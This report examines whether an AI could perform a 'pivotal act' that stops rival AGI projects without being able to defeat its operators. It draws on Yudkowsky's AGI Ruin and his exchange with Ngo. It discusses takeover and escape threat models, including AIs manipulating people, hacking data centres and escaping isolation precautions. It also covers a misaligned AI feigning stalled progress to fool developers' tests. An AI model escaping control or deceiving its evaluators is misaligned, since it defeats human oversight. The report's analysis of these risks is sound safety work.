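# Whether an AI can master one world-changing task without general dangerous capability

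## What is the task, and what would make an AI that can do it dangerous?

Many researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do, and the far more capable systems that might follow it. Some argue that such a system could kill everyone if it pursued aims its makers did not intend. An obvious way to avoid this danger is to build an AI that does one useful task extremely well and cannot do anything else.

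Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, thinks that this way out does not exist. He believes the danger will last until somebody uses an AI to stop everyone else from building a lethal one. He also believes that any AI able to do that would have general dangerous capability, meaning it could model people and the world, and plan across domains, well enough to overpower or escape the people in charge of it. This report calls that the inseparability claim, and it concerns only this one very large task. Yudkowsky accepts that harmless specialist programs exist, such as the chess programs that have beaten every human player for years, but he thinks no program of that kind could do this task.

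### The situation Yudkowsky assumes

The argument starts from a race between AI developers, which Yudkowsky discussed in a written exchange in September 2021 with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who is more hopeful about the outcome. In Yudkowsky's sketch, developers learn how to build AGI and how to scale it far above human level. If a lot of other things go well, only a few groups can do this at first, and they have the sense not to scale it as far as they can. That lasts between three months and two years, until too many groups have the code and one of them scales it all the way. That one system can still kill the staff of a developer that was careful with its own.

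Yudkowsky gave similar figures in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, an essay announced in MIRI (2022). He wrote that two years after the leading group is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He argued that because chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, weaker and weaker groups will be able to do the same with less computing power. An agreement among the big developers to hold back would only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

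Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AGI Ruin*, found this premise the least convincing in the essay. He argues that some discoveries are possible for decades before anyone makes them, and that a leading team may have skill or know-how that the sixth-best team lacks. He suspects that much of Yudkowsky's confidence comes from expecting someone to steal the leader's code. Eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, responded to the essay point by point in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). Most of those who commented on whether the world could refrain from building AGI called it unclear, and one thought that cooperation among Western laboratories alone might be enough.

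The length of the lead also affects how capable the AI must be. A modest AI that needs ten years to make a difference might help if the rivals arrive in fifteen years, but not if they arrive in two.

### Pivotal acts and "melt all GPUs"

A pivotal act is a deliberate act, usually done with an advanced AI, that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's original definition was wider and covered any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. He also asked people not to stretch the term, and *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* repeats that request for readers who had picked up the phrase from context. The term is tempting to stretch because almost any decent piece of work indirectly helps a little with survival. For example, a program that speeds up mathematics may speed up safety research, but it isn't a pivotal act if it leaves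 the world in the same danger as before.

One of Yudkowsky's examples shows how large a difference a pivotal act has to make, and that it need not destroy anything. Suppose an AI builds a device that scans human brains, and its owners use the device to run fifty researchers as software at 10,000 times normal speed. The safety problem would still be unsolved, but each researcher would have about 10,000 years of working time for every year that passes outside, an advantage nobody else would have.

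The stock example is more violent. In the exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that builds self-replicating, molecular-scale machines, releases them into the open air and uses them only to melt every GPU (graphics processing unit) on Earth. Developers train and run most large AI systems on these chips, so nobody would be able to train a rival system for a long time.

Yudkowsky says that melting the GPUs is not his plan, because the machines would have to work in the complicated open world, where making them do exactly what their owners want would be needlessly hard. In his discussion with Ngo, he said he had another act in mind that would be easier to do safely, but he did not name it. Every sufficiently strong act that he knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that people can make in public and still get a hearing. Melting the GPUs stands in for the act he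 has in mind. In *AGI Ruin* he called it "a mild overestimate for the rough power level" of what would be needed. He adds that it must be an overestimate, since otherwise it would be the least demanding act available and he could not deny that it was his plan.

This makes the example an awkward measure for the inseparability claim, which depends on how much ability the *least* demanding pivotal act needs. Yudkowsky's example needs somewhat more than that minimum, and he keeps his own candidate for the minimum private. If the true minimum is much lower than he thinks, a limited AI has a better chance of reaching it. Mowshowitz suspects that much easier acts than burning all GPUs may exist. He also says that he would not publish one if he found it, so he does not take the public silence as strong evidence that there are none.

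### The case against a limited AI in "AGI Ruin"

In points 5, 6, 7 and 9 of the essay, Yudkowsky argues that a weak AI would not be enough. MIRI later published an edition that replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use" in points 6 and 7 but keeps the older wording further down the list. The argument is the same in both editions.

In point 5, he argues against building a weak system and declaring victory. People often ask him why nobody uses AI only for some task X, which sounds safe. Sometimes he answers that X in fact takes powerful thinking that is not safe at all. More often he answers that X is safe but will not prevent Facebook AI Research, his standard example of a laboratory that scoffs at the danger, from destroying the world six months later. Safety alone is not enough, he argues, since a sponge is also very safe. Of the DeepMind researchers who commented on this point, two agreed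 and three disagreed. One of the three thought that narrow AI could help people cooperate, which would let a weak system matter without overpowering anybody.

In point 6 he says that, while only a few groups have AGI, one of them must instead use it for a single very large task that stops the others, and must get the AI to do that task as intended. His standard for alignment, which means getting an AI to do what its makers intend, is low here. He would accept a powerful AGI that carries out the task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. In his view, many safety schemes fail when someone asks how to use them on a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world, because either the system turns out to be too weak to do that, or it is strong enough and the scheme can no longer control it.

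Many researchers reject the premise that a single act is needed. Point 6 was among the points the DeepMind group disputed most, and Andrew Critch argues in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) that many institutions and states should make the change piece by piece. The question about abilities remains either way, because a coalition that wants an AI to do what people cannot do themselves also needs to know whether a harmless AI could do it.

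Point 7 is the centre of the matter. A weak pivotal act would be an act that stops every rival project, that a safely weak AI could perform, and that people cannot already perform without it. Yudkowsky says that there are none. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. If people could stop all the rival projects unaided, they could go and do it today.
2. They cannot, because the rivals do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as they are.
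3. So they must rely on an AI that can do things they could not work out how to do, and were not close to working out.
4. It takes a lot of power to change the world that much, and nothing with that much power is safe by being weak.

He contrasts this with a proposal of the acceptable kind, which is to have GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments about everything on Twitter. That might be nice, but it would not stop anyone from building anything.

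Critch quotes the core of this passage and thinks it is correct, but he takes it as a reason not to attempt pivotal acts. Three of the DeepMind commenters also agreed, each with a condition, such as that "pivotal act" means a discrete and powerful action that overturns the whole situation. The one who disagreed thought there might be engineering solutions that do not involve a high degree of general-purpose agency, meaning the pursuit of outcomes in the world through plans that adapt to obstacles.

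Yudkowsky's evidence is that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and have not found one. Mowshowitz thinks this is weaker evidence than it seems, since people who search in the same circles tend to share the same blind spots. The argument also has a gap between its third and fourth steps, because an AI could do something that no person can and still be hopeless at everything else. In point 7, Yudkowsky asserts more than he argues that this cannot happen at the scale of a pivotal act. His reasons are mostly in point 8, which compares driving red cars with driving blue ones. The claim in point 7 may also be a tautology.

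Yudkowsky concludes in point 9 that whoever runs an AI for a pivotal act will be running something that could kill everybody, and will depend on having designed it so that it does not. He compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless somebody actively maintains the properties that prevent it. One DeepMind researcher came close to flatly denying the inseparability claim, objecting that people with the help of narrow AI could end the period of danger without any system having dangerous capabilities.

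### Three things people mean by "dangerous"

A person who calls an AI dangerous may mean that it could defeat its operators if it tried, that it is inclined to try, or that someone could use it to do harm while it follows orders. Arguments about AI risk easily shift from one of these to another, and keeping the meanings separate clarifies much of the disagreement over pivotal acts.

Ability is the most concrete of them. In point 3 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky lists some levels of ability at which a mistake could be fatal, without specifying what the AI wants. An AI might be clever enough to get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to assemble a dangerous device. It might build something smarter than itself on machines it has broken into. Or it might understand people well enough to manipulate them like machinery, in which case any two-way channel to a human would be enough.

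Whether an AI would be inclined to cause harm is a separate question, and experts disagree about it. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin, an interviewer, that he knows no particularly compelling argument that AI systems will end up with catastrophic goals by default, though he finds the possibility plausible enough to spend his career on. A Lawfare reviewer of a later book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares likewise treats how difficult alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity as separate open questions.

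People can misuse an AI even if it would never rebel and could not defeat them if it did. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the raw power that artificial superintelligence will confer, along with the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. A program that could only design poisons would never escape from its owners, but a murderer could still use it.

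The dispute over weak pivotal acts is mainly about what an AI is able to do. The appeal of a limited AI is that its owners would not have to settle its goals, which would not matter if it could not overpower anyone. Misuse would still be a risk, because whoever controls a machine that can stop every other AI project on Earth has a great deal of power, however obedient the machine is. A successful design for a narrow pivotal AI would therefore answer Yudkowsky's objection but not Nielsen's worry about misuse.

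### Narrow, general and passively safe

A narrow system is competent in one domain and has little or no competence outside it. A general system works across many domains, including some it wasn't specifically trained for. The difference is a matter of degree, and it concerns how many things a system can do rather than how well it does them. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is narrow but far better at its task than any person, while a mediocre chatbot can do many things, but not well.

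Yudkowsky treats at least some narrow systems as harmless. He has turned from pivotal acts by a single developer to politics, and in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* he called for an end to advanced AI development. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which the *Lawfare* reviewer discussed, he and Soares ask for a halt to large-scale general AI everywhere, possibly with an exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold.

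A passively safe system is safe because it lacks the ability to do great harm, whatever it tries. Even if its training went wrong and its operators are careless, it has no means of hurting many people. An AI that could kill everyone is not passively safe, even if it always refuses to, and is comparable to the nuclear core in point 9.

A system can be passively safe in two ways. It can be weak at everything, like the sponge, which point 5 covers well enough, or it can be very strong at one thing and too weak elsewhere to use that strength against people. Being narrow does not guarantee the second kind of safety. A system that was superhuman only at breaking into computers, or only at persuasion, might still be dangerous, because an AI would need those skills to escape its operators. The choice of domain therefore matters as much as how narrow the system is. A candidate for a weak pivotal act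 has to lie in a domain where superhuman skill is enough to stop every rival project but gives the AI no power over its operators.

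## Is the claim true by definition?

Yudkowsky says that no weak pivotal act exists. Such an act would have to stop every rival, be possible for a passively safe AI, and be impossible for people without an AI. A reader might suspect that these conditions contradict each other, as "married" and "bachelor" do, so that the claim is true by definition and contains no information about AI.

The claim is true by definition if "weak" means "unable to change the world much", because stopping every AI project on Earth would be a very big change. It is also true by definition if "weak" means "no more capable than people", because people could then do whatever the AI could and would not need it. One defender of the claim comes close to this second meaning by arguing that an AI weak enough to be safe without alignment cannot do anything that a committed group of people couldn't. That is false as a general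 statement, since a chess program is harmless and plays chess better than any group of people.

Yudkowsky's wording makes it easy to object that his claim is true by definition. He says that nothing with the power to stop the rivals is weak enough to be safe. This is trivial if "power" means the size of the effect, but it is a substantial claim that needs evidence if "power" means the ability to defeat people. A reader can switch between the two meanings without noticing.

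An exchange on a web forum shows how this happens. A reader who had often seen the phrase "there are no weak pivotal acts" but could not find an explanation of it asked why tiny robots that eat only evil AGIs would not count as one. The reader guessed that such robots might be too active to be weak, or illegal, or that even a well-meaning superintelligence might not be able to make them accurate enough to leave other machines alone. Someone answered that a weak act is safe because the AI is weak, so an act that would end in catastrophe if the AI were misaligned does not qualify. The reader, who had taken "weak" to mean politically harmless, concluded that on this definition a weak pivotal act was "very hard (probably impossible)".

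The definition in that answer is fine, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Whether the act qualifies depends on what else an AI able to design the robots could do, and nobody in the exchange looked into that. Other replies said the robots might mutate and start eating other things, but did not discuss the AI that designed them.

### Scoring a system twice

Yudkowsky does not seem to intend the claim to be true by definition. In point 11 of the essay, in MIRI's edition, he says that weak pivotal acts are unknown, "and not for want of people looking for them". Looking for them would be odd if the definition ruled them out. Mowshowitz also summarises the point as a matter of present knowledge, saying that the only *known* acts that would stop further powerful AGIs require a powerful AGI.

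The claim has content if each system gets two separate scores. Let T be a system's ability at the task, and let D be its ability to defeat its operators if it tried. Let τ be the lowest T that is enough to stop every rival, and let δ be the lowest D at which the operators would lose. The claim is then:

For every system that anyone can build, if T ≥ τ, then D ≥ δ.

A weak pivotal act needs a system with T ≥ τ and D < δ. The definitions of T and D don't connect the two, so finding out whether such a system is possible requires more than the definitions.

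The words "that anyone can build" matter because Yudkowsky writes in MIRI's edition that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle". He imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work, and thinks that people who had it could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. A book can't overpower its readers, so if T counts help as well as action, an object with a very high T and a D of zero is conceivable by his own account. Somebody would still have to write the book, and he presumably thinks that only a dangerous mind could do that any time soon. But that is a claim about how people could get such an object, and it might be false.

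Both thresholds depend on circumstances outside the AI. τ depends on how many rivals there are and how much of the work people can do themselves, and δ depends on the operators' precautions. If the operators run the AI on an isolated machine, wipe its memory after every answer and have experts check its output, it would need a higher D to beat them than if they gave it an internet connection. Yudkowsky expects such precautions to fail, because an AI with much greater general intelligence than people could probably escape through any output that people look at. That may be true of a general AI, but it is no evidence about a specialist that is very bad at understanding people.

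### What "dangerous" has to mean

Whether the claim is true also depends on what counts as danger. Two useful test cases are AlphaFold and a nuclear weapon, which has enormous physical power but no intelligence.

The claim that every system able to perform a pivotal act is dangerous would be true by definition if "dangerous" meant able to have any large effect on the world, since a pivotal act is by definition a large effect. But AlphaFold would then also count as dangerous if it changed biology enough, and so would a vaccine that ended a disease. Yudkowsky cannot mean this, given that he and Soares were willing to consider an exception for systems like AlphaFold in their proposed ban.

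If "dangerous" means "able to defeat its operators", the claim is testable. AlphaFold has almost no ability to defeat its operators, and neither does a nuclear bomb. The bomb shows that something can have immense physical power without being able to outwit its owners, so the amount of power a pivotal act requires doesn't settle whether an AI that performs it must be dangerous in this sense. The bomb is still not passively safe, because a careless or malicious owner can destroy a city with it. An AI for a weak pivotal act would have to be safe from both rebellion and accidents, and an inability to defeat its operators would rule out only rebellion.

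Nuclear weapons don't make a pivotal act possible either. People already have them, and bombing every chip factory on Earth would mostly delay AGI. Within a generation, people could rebuild the factories or find algorithms good enough to run an AGI on the old chips.

There is a good argument that the two scores correlate for acts that work by overpowering the rivals. The rivals are AI laboratories with plans and defended computers, and the act has to defeat those plans. The operators are usually an AI laboratory too, and an AI that can break into every other well-defended data centre can presumably take over its own. For these acts, T is more or less a measure of D, so the claim is again nearly a tautology, though a more informative one.

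The argument is weaker for acts that don't require defeating anyone. If an AI designed the brain scanner in Yudkowsky's example, its owners would gain an enormous lead, but the AI would not have shown that it could defeat a laboratory. Operators also have some advantages that their rivals lack, since they can switch the machine off or cut its network connection.

The inseparability claim is stricter than this, and so easier to refute, because it is about defeating the operators through general planning. A counterexample would be a program that could break into any computer on Earth and shut down every AI project that way, but understood nothing about people, biology or money. All of its danger would come from one skill. It might still escape from its operators, so it would not be passively safe and would not give anyone a weak pivotal act. A person could therefore reject the inseparability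 claim and still believe that there are no weak pivotal acts.

Some broader versions of the claim are false. The bomb shows that something can have great power over the world without general planning ability. AlphaFold shows that an AI can be far better than people at a hard intellectual problem without being able to plan against them. But nobody has used AlphaFold to stop other people from building AGI, and there is no obvious way to do so. Neither example refutes the narrower claim, about pivotal acts that people cannot yet perform, and it remains open.

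### "We would have done it already"

Yudkowsky infers that people need an AI that can do what they cannot, because otherwise they would already have stopped the rivals. That inference only requires the AI to be better than people at something, as a chess program is.

People can also be unable to do something because they lack the time, even if they know how. Yudkowsky's uploaded researchers would be no smarter than before, but they would have a decisive advantage because they ran so much faster. An AI might likewise achieve something that no group of people could finish before the rivals arrived, by doing a vast amount of ordinary work, each step of which a competent person could follow. An AI that exceeds people only in how much work it can do is less alarming than one whose ideas nobody can understand. This doesn't prove it safe, since a great deal of ordinary hacking might also be enough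 for it to escape.

Some critics go further and argue that pivotal acts are held back by physical production rather than by intelligence. Any new machine needs factories, materials and supply chains, which take time to put in place however good the design is. If these critics are right, the inference is based on the wrong obstacle. But this does little to help the case for a weak pivotal act, because a harmless AI would have to wait for the factories too.

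The "already" in the inference is also doubtful, because people often don't do things they are able to do, either because they disagree or because they do not see the need. Yudkowsky now asks governments to shut down advanced AI development, which they could do without help from an AI but have not done. When people have the means to act but will not agree to use them, a modest AI might help by changing what they are willing to do. Yudkowsky dismisses the usual suggestions of this kind as far too weak to stop anyone. He may be right about them, but that is a judgement about politics and does not follow from the definition of "pivotal".

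Point 11 in MIRI's edition contains a better reason for doubt. Developers can make an AI very good at something by letting it practise millions of times where attempts are easy to repeat and failure is harmless. Yudkowsky says that no known skill gained this way would be enough to save the world. An AI could not practise burning all the GPUs a thousand times, for example, because people would notice after the first attempt. It would have to succeed at something far from its training, and he thinks this requires reasoning that works well beyond the situations it has practised. He could be wrong, and this would be fairly clear if someone found a domain where practice is easy to repeat and harmless, and where mastery would be enough to stop the rivals.

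### Useful before dangerous

Another criticism is that Yudkowsky relies on a sudden jump in ability. According to *Continuity Assumptions*, people who expect a jump tend to divide AI systems into weak ones that won't kill anybody and won't help with alignment, and strong ones that would help but will kill everyone by default. If progress is continuous, there must also be systems in between. One of these might be slightly superhuman in a useful field and fairly general, but still bad at making plans to kill everyone. Developers could keep testing such a system for deception during training and stop when the results got worse.

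A reply to an earlier version of this criticism was that Yudkowsky's argument does not need a jump. The reply's author expects one, but pointed out that smooth progress helps only if AI becomes useful enough before it becomes dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ability rises smoothly from 0 to 100, and that an AI can kill everyone at 60 and perform a pivotal act at 80. There is an in-between system at 70, as the critics say, but it is dangerous and not yet useful enough. If the two thresholds are swapped, the system at 70 can perform the act and cannot kill everyone. Smooth progress guarantees that somebody passes through 70, but it does not determine which threshold comes first.

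A comment on *Continuity Assumptions* makes the same point using dates. However slow the transition, there will be a date when an uncontrolled AI could first kill everyone, and a date when people and their AI could first perform a pivotal act. On this reading, Yudkowsky claims that the first date comes before the second. *Continuity Assumptions* itself accepts that continuity does not make AI safe.

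The gap between the two dates also has to be long enough to use. In the same discussion, a commenter imagined a new learning algorithm that reaches the level of a preschool child after 24 hours of training and superintelligence after another 24. This progress is continuous, but a system that is both safe and useful for only a few hours would not do much good. The post's author answered that developers watching closely could stop the training near human level. Another commenter objected that a misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving around then. The answer therefore works only if D is still low enough for the developers' tests to be reliable.

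Another participant in the wider debate argued that an AI may be useful without being able to perform a pivotal act. Yudkowsky seems to accept that people cannot sensibly attempt a pivotal act now but can sensibly do alignment research. On this argument, there should then be some range of ability in which an AI does that research better than any person but still could not perform a pivotal act. The range may be so narrow that AI passes through it very quickly. The same participant read Yudkowsky as favouring a different approach, an AI that can design molecular machines but cannot manipulate people. If that reading is right, Yudkowsky did not think that the definitions alone rule out separating the two skills.

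The existence of this range doesn't show that it is safe. An AI that was better than everyone at alignment research might need to understand deception and how agents plan, and some people think this makes the research itself a dangerous skill. Such an AI would not be performing a pivotal act either, since the rivals could carry on while it worked. But if people used its results to build an aligned AI that did stop the rivals, the research AI would have been decisive for survival with less ability than a pivotal act requires, even though its own work was not one.

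### The challenge to name one

The person who insisted that usefulness must come before danger also suggested that critics could answer by naming an act. They would have to think it reasonably likely to work, but they would not have to prove it. Both sides could then argue about whether the act was really useful and safe.

This demand is fair, and it exposes the weaknesses of vague proposals. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch imagined an "AI immune system" that many states and companies would build in pieces. The internet would become much more secure, and a network of devices would use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. Critch offered this as a simplified illustration and said it would need many more details. Yudkowsky asked how secure "way more secure" was, who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would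 happen to countries that refused. He said people could not judge whether the proposal was less frightening than his own until Critch made it less vague. Another commenter pointed out that anything able to recognise rogue AI would probably be a large, complicated computer system, which a clever AI could hack. The proposal had sounded much milder than melting GPUs partly because Critch had left these details out.

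But how strongly a failure to name an act suggests that none exists depends on how likely the search was to find and publish one. Suppose somebody starts out thinking it equally likely that a weak pivotal act exists or does not. If a search would find and publish an existing act 80 per cent of the time, an unsuccessful search should reduce the probability that one exists from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent. If it would do so only 20 per cent of the time, the probability should fall only to about 44 per cent. These numbers are made up, but the public search is probably closer to the second case, since neither Mowshowitz nor Yudkowsky would publish a good candidate.

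A defender of the claim can reject any candidate task with one of two replies. If the task looks easy, the defender can ask why nobody has done it already. If it looks hard, the defender can say that any AI able to do it would be dangerous. Either reply may be right in a particular case, but giving one of them every time, without looking at what the AI would have to be able to do, turns the claim back into a tautology. To avoid this, the defender would have to name the dangerous skill that the task requires and explain why the AI could not do the task without it.

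One good counterexample would refute the claim. Its defenders cannot prove it by showing that proposed counterexamples fail, however many they reject, so they need a positive reason to think that an AI able to stop every rival must also be able to defeat its operators.

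## Why might skill at one hard task bring general planning with it?

Yudkowsky argues that the hard parts of a pivotal act and the hard parts of defeating people require the same way of thinking. An AI that learned it for one purpose would also have it for the other, whatever its developers intended. He defended this at length in his 2021 exchange with Ngo and gave a short version in point 8 of *AGI Ruin* the following year. There he writes that the best methods for solving the problems people want solved are also the easiest for training to find, and that they carry over readily to problems people would rather the AI did not solve.

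Nobody in the exchange set the argument out in steps, and Yudkowsky asked readers not to call any one part of it his main argument, since what he says depends on what the other person finds hard to believe. Its parts fit together roughly like this:

1. An act that stops every rival involves many different hard problems, and the AI cannot practise some of them beforehand.
2. Solving such problems means searching through possible designs and actions for ones that would produce the wanted result.
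3. When developers train an AI on enough problems of this kind, training usually arrives at one general method of searching before it arrives at a separate trick for each problem.
4. The general method also works on the problem of getting past people, or needs only small changes to do so.
5. So the first AI able to perform a pivotal act will also be able to defeat its operators, unless its developers do something difficult to prevent it.

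Most of the dispute is about what training produces and how far the result carries over to people. Both are questions of fact, and the answers could differ by task.

The conclusion covers only the *first* capable AI, so it is weaker than the claim that the abilities are inseparable. Yudkowsky asked himself whether an AI could be good at designing nanosystems (molecular-scale machines) without being superhuman at manipulating people. His answer began "Perhaps, but not by default". In his scenario, that possibility makes little practical difference, because somebody else would build the usual design before the careful developers found an unusual one.

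### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky's example is an AI that learns to drive red cars. Its developers train it by gradient descent, repeatedly making small changes to the program's adjustable numbers in the direction that improves the driving. Every car in the training is red, but the resulting program responds to the road, the traffic and the car's speed, none of which depends on the paint. It can therefore drive a blue car without having trained on one.

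Yudkowsky says that developers might get an AI that drives red cars to *refuse* to drive blue ones, but leaving blue cars out of its training wouldn't be enough to make it unable to drive them. Even if it never drives a blue car, it may be one small change away from driving one well. He grants that someone could in principle build a red-car driver that is hopeless with blue cars, but he doesn't expect gradient descent to find that kind first.

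In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from the future. He recalls that researchers used the sigmoid formula in most neural networks for decades before they discovered the ReLU, a simpler formula that worked better. The textbook might likewise contain a simple recipe for an AI that masters one world-changing task without general dangerous capability.

The comparison with red and blue cars makes the conclusion look easier to reach than it is, because the subject of a problem affects how to solve it far more than a car's color affects how to drive it. A program trained on red cars would probably be useless at flying a red helicopter, even though both tasks involve steering and judging distances. The example shows what would follow if designing molecular machines and manipulating people were as alike as driving red and blue cars, but Yudkowsky still has to show that they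 are.

He thinks so because both are searches of the same form. The AI looks for an action *a* that makes S(f(*a*)) as high as possible, where f is what the world does in response and S is the score given to the result. For an engineer, *a* might be the design of a bridge, f the physics of steel, and S whether the bridge stands. For a prisoner, *a* might be a sentence spoken to a guard, f the guard's reaction, and S whether the door opens.

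Written this way, the two problems look alike, but they have different f's. Even a very good model of steel doesn't help an AI predict what guards will do. If developers could give an AI a model of molecules and nothing else, it might search that model very well and still have no idea what to say to a person. Yudkowsky answers that the general abilities he worries about come from being able to learn *new* domains, and that an AI that can work out an unfamiliar f for itself can work out people too. The danger of building an AI to perform a pivotal act therefore depends largely on whether the act requires this kind of learning or only a very good search inside a model that people have already built.

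### One method or many modules

Yudkowsky had a related argument with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson thought an AI would need training in many specific domains, and that what it learned in one would not carry over to the others. If so, a highly capable AI would be a large collection of modules, and developers could leave out the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky pointed to the human brain, which has areas for vision and for coordinating movement but no area for designing cars. People design cars using abilities that evolved for something else.

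Yudkowsky believes that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, proved Hanson wrong. It had a simpler architecture and a wider range of abilities than even Yudkowsky had told Hanson to expect. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence against Hanson, but he thought it was also some evidence against Yudkowsky, because it could do several reasoning tasks without being much of an agent. Ngo would have been much less hopeful if developers had needed to train AIs to act in complicated simulated worlds before the AIs could reason.

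Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 was a mass of memorised shallow patterns, very unlike anything natural selection had produced, and he suspected that making it bigger would not be enough to reach true AGI. Developers have since trained language models to carry out long tasks, so GPT-3's passivity is no longer a good guide to the limits of this technology.

GPT-3 also falls short as evidence for Yudkowsky's argument. It learned from text on almost every subject, so its breadth shows that one architecture can learn many subjects when it is trained on all of them. The shared-method argument requires that training on one subject also produce skill in others without training on them, and the best example of that is the human species.

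### The argument from human evolution

People can do astrophysics and build nuclear reactors, although evolution never selected for either ability. Yudkowsky sketched how this could have happened. Early humans may have benefited from chipping neat flint handaxes, perhaps because these attracted mates. Later, outwitting other humans brought larger gains, which favoured brains that could model other minds. People could also use this ability to think about themselves, and that made their intelligence much more general. All of this happened on the same savannah, and the reward was still leaving more descendants. The genes selected for making handaxes and scheming turned out to be good enough for running nuclear power plants too.

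Ngo suggested that developers could measure the danger by comparing how much extra reward an AI nanoengineer would get in training from starting to model humans with how much it would get from improving at nanoengineering. If modeling humans would add almost no reward, training would seem unlikely to produce a manipulator. Yudkowsky replied that humans got nuclear power without being rewarded for it, so an ability can arise as a by-product even if training never rewards it.

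This is a good reply, but in his own story evolution directly rewarded humans for outwitting each other, and engineering ability was a by-product. To become dangerous, the nanoengineer would have to develop in the opposite order, starting with engineering and gaining the ability to outwit others as a by-product. Human history is good evidence that brains shaped by social competition can learn physics, but much weaker evidence that an AI shaped by physics would learn to compete socially.

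Ngo also argued that humans are unusually general because they can't inherit their parents' knowledge genetically. The genome is too small to store it, so every child has to learn about the world from scratch, and evolution had to produce good general learners. A neural network doesn't have this genomic bottleneck, because developers can save and copy everything it has learned.

Yudkowsky accepted this, and it came up again in follow-up notes by him and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and funds AI safety research. Tallinn observed that AI developers already use tricks that work on a similar principle, such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it can't rely too much on any one of them. Yudkowsky described a hopeful scheme in which an AI becomes powerful enough for a pivotal act while generalising less than people do, because its network is enormous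 and a human genome is tiny. He worried that good behaviour taught to such an AI in safe situations would also carry over less well to the dangerous one where it matters. The AI might also need a huge number of examples, and he didn't see how anyone could get these for nanoengineering, where simulating the real world takes too much computation.

The worry about behaviour hardly applies to a passively safe AI, which does not have to behave well. The shortage of examples is a bigger obstacle to building a narrow nanoengineer, because if its developers can't let it practise either, it will have to work things out for itself.

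Yudkowsky also considered an AI that designs nanosystems the way a beaver builds dams, with a set of specialised skills and no general ability to learn new domains. He is doubtful, partly because animals have not got very far this way. Many would benefit from iron claws, but none of them mine ore and smelt it with charcoal. He doesn't think comparisons with animals are reliable, though, since no animal plays chess and computers play it very well. Ngo added that things that are trivial for engineers, such as wheels, can be very hard for evolution to produce, and that people could make up for what a less general AI lacks.

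### From proofs to nanosystems

The tasks in the exchange fall into a rough order by how much general planning each seems to need, with formal proof needing the least. The AI receives a mathematical statement and produces a proof that a computer can check, and neither has to be about anything in the physical world. Yudkowsky thinks an AI might plausibly become superhuman at this without becoming an agent.

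Drawing conclusions from data that someone else collected is harder. Ngo's example is a file of results from a particle collider. The AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and decide which of them best explains the data. No program can confirm a scientific theory the way it can confirm a proof, so people have to understand the theory and judge it. But the AI still has no influence on the events it studies. Yudkowsky called this kind of work "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science".

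Active science includes designing experiments, which requires an AI to choose actions for their consequences. The AI also has to estimate the value of information, meaning how much better its later decisions would be if it knew an experiment's result. Suppose a molecular hinge keeps jamming, and there are two equally likely explanations, each calling for a different repair. Without an experiment, the AI picks the right repair half the time. An experiment that identifies the right explanation 90 per cent of the time raises its chance of success by 40 percentage points, from 50 to 90 per cent. An experiment that would give the same result under both explanations has no value, however precise it is. To work this out, the AI has to predict the result of each experiment under each explanation, which is already a kind of planning.

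Engineering nanosystems requires more, because the AI has to make something happen as well as find something out. Yudkowsky imagines protein factories that build nanofactories, which then build the machines, and every stage has to work with the next. In his notes with Tallinn, he said he strongly suspects that this takes imaginative reasoning, meaning the ability to find new courses of action that will work for reasons nobody has yet seen in practice. Developers can't simulate the domain perfectly and let an AI make a trillion attempts.

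Ngo proposed alignment research as a pivotal act. Yudkowsky objected that it would involve writing AI code and modelling human psychology in tremendous detail. He would rather have a superintelligence work only on nanosystems, which he considers lethally dangerous, but less so than alignment research.

By ranking the tasks in this way, Yudkowsky accepts that an AI could have some of these abilities without the others. For example, it could interpret data without being good at designing experiments. But he knows of no pivotal act that needs only the easier tasks. Each task in the ranking requires more foresight than the one before, but not necessarily more understanding of people. A molecular factory can be very complicated even if its design involves no humans. To conclude that an AI able to design one could also outwit its operators, we would still have to claim that one general method does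 both.

### Can understanding outrun agency?

Ngo hopes that AIs will become much better than people at understanding the world before they are strongly superhuman at seeking power. He argued that a system trained mainly to make predictions would by default lack much of what people use to pursue their goals. The visual cortex, for instance, does something very impressive, but Ngo would say it recognises patterns rather than searches for a plan.

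Yudkowsky agreed, and remarked that it is no coincidence that no animal consists of nothing but a visual cortex. If pattern recognition alone were enough for a pivotal act, he said, that would instantly become the main direction of research. (He also denies that an AI becomes safe just because it writes its plans down instead of carrying them out, but that is a question about goals.)

Ngo observes in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that AIs have met several "grand challenges" of the field, including chess, with far less generality than people expected them to need. People may be overestimating the generality that science needs in the same way. This record gives Ngo's view some support, but it is only indirect evidence about pivotal acts, because winning at chess could not have stopped a rival laboratory.

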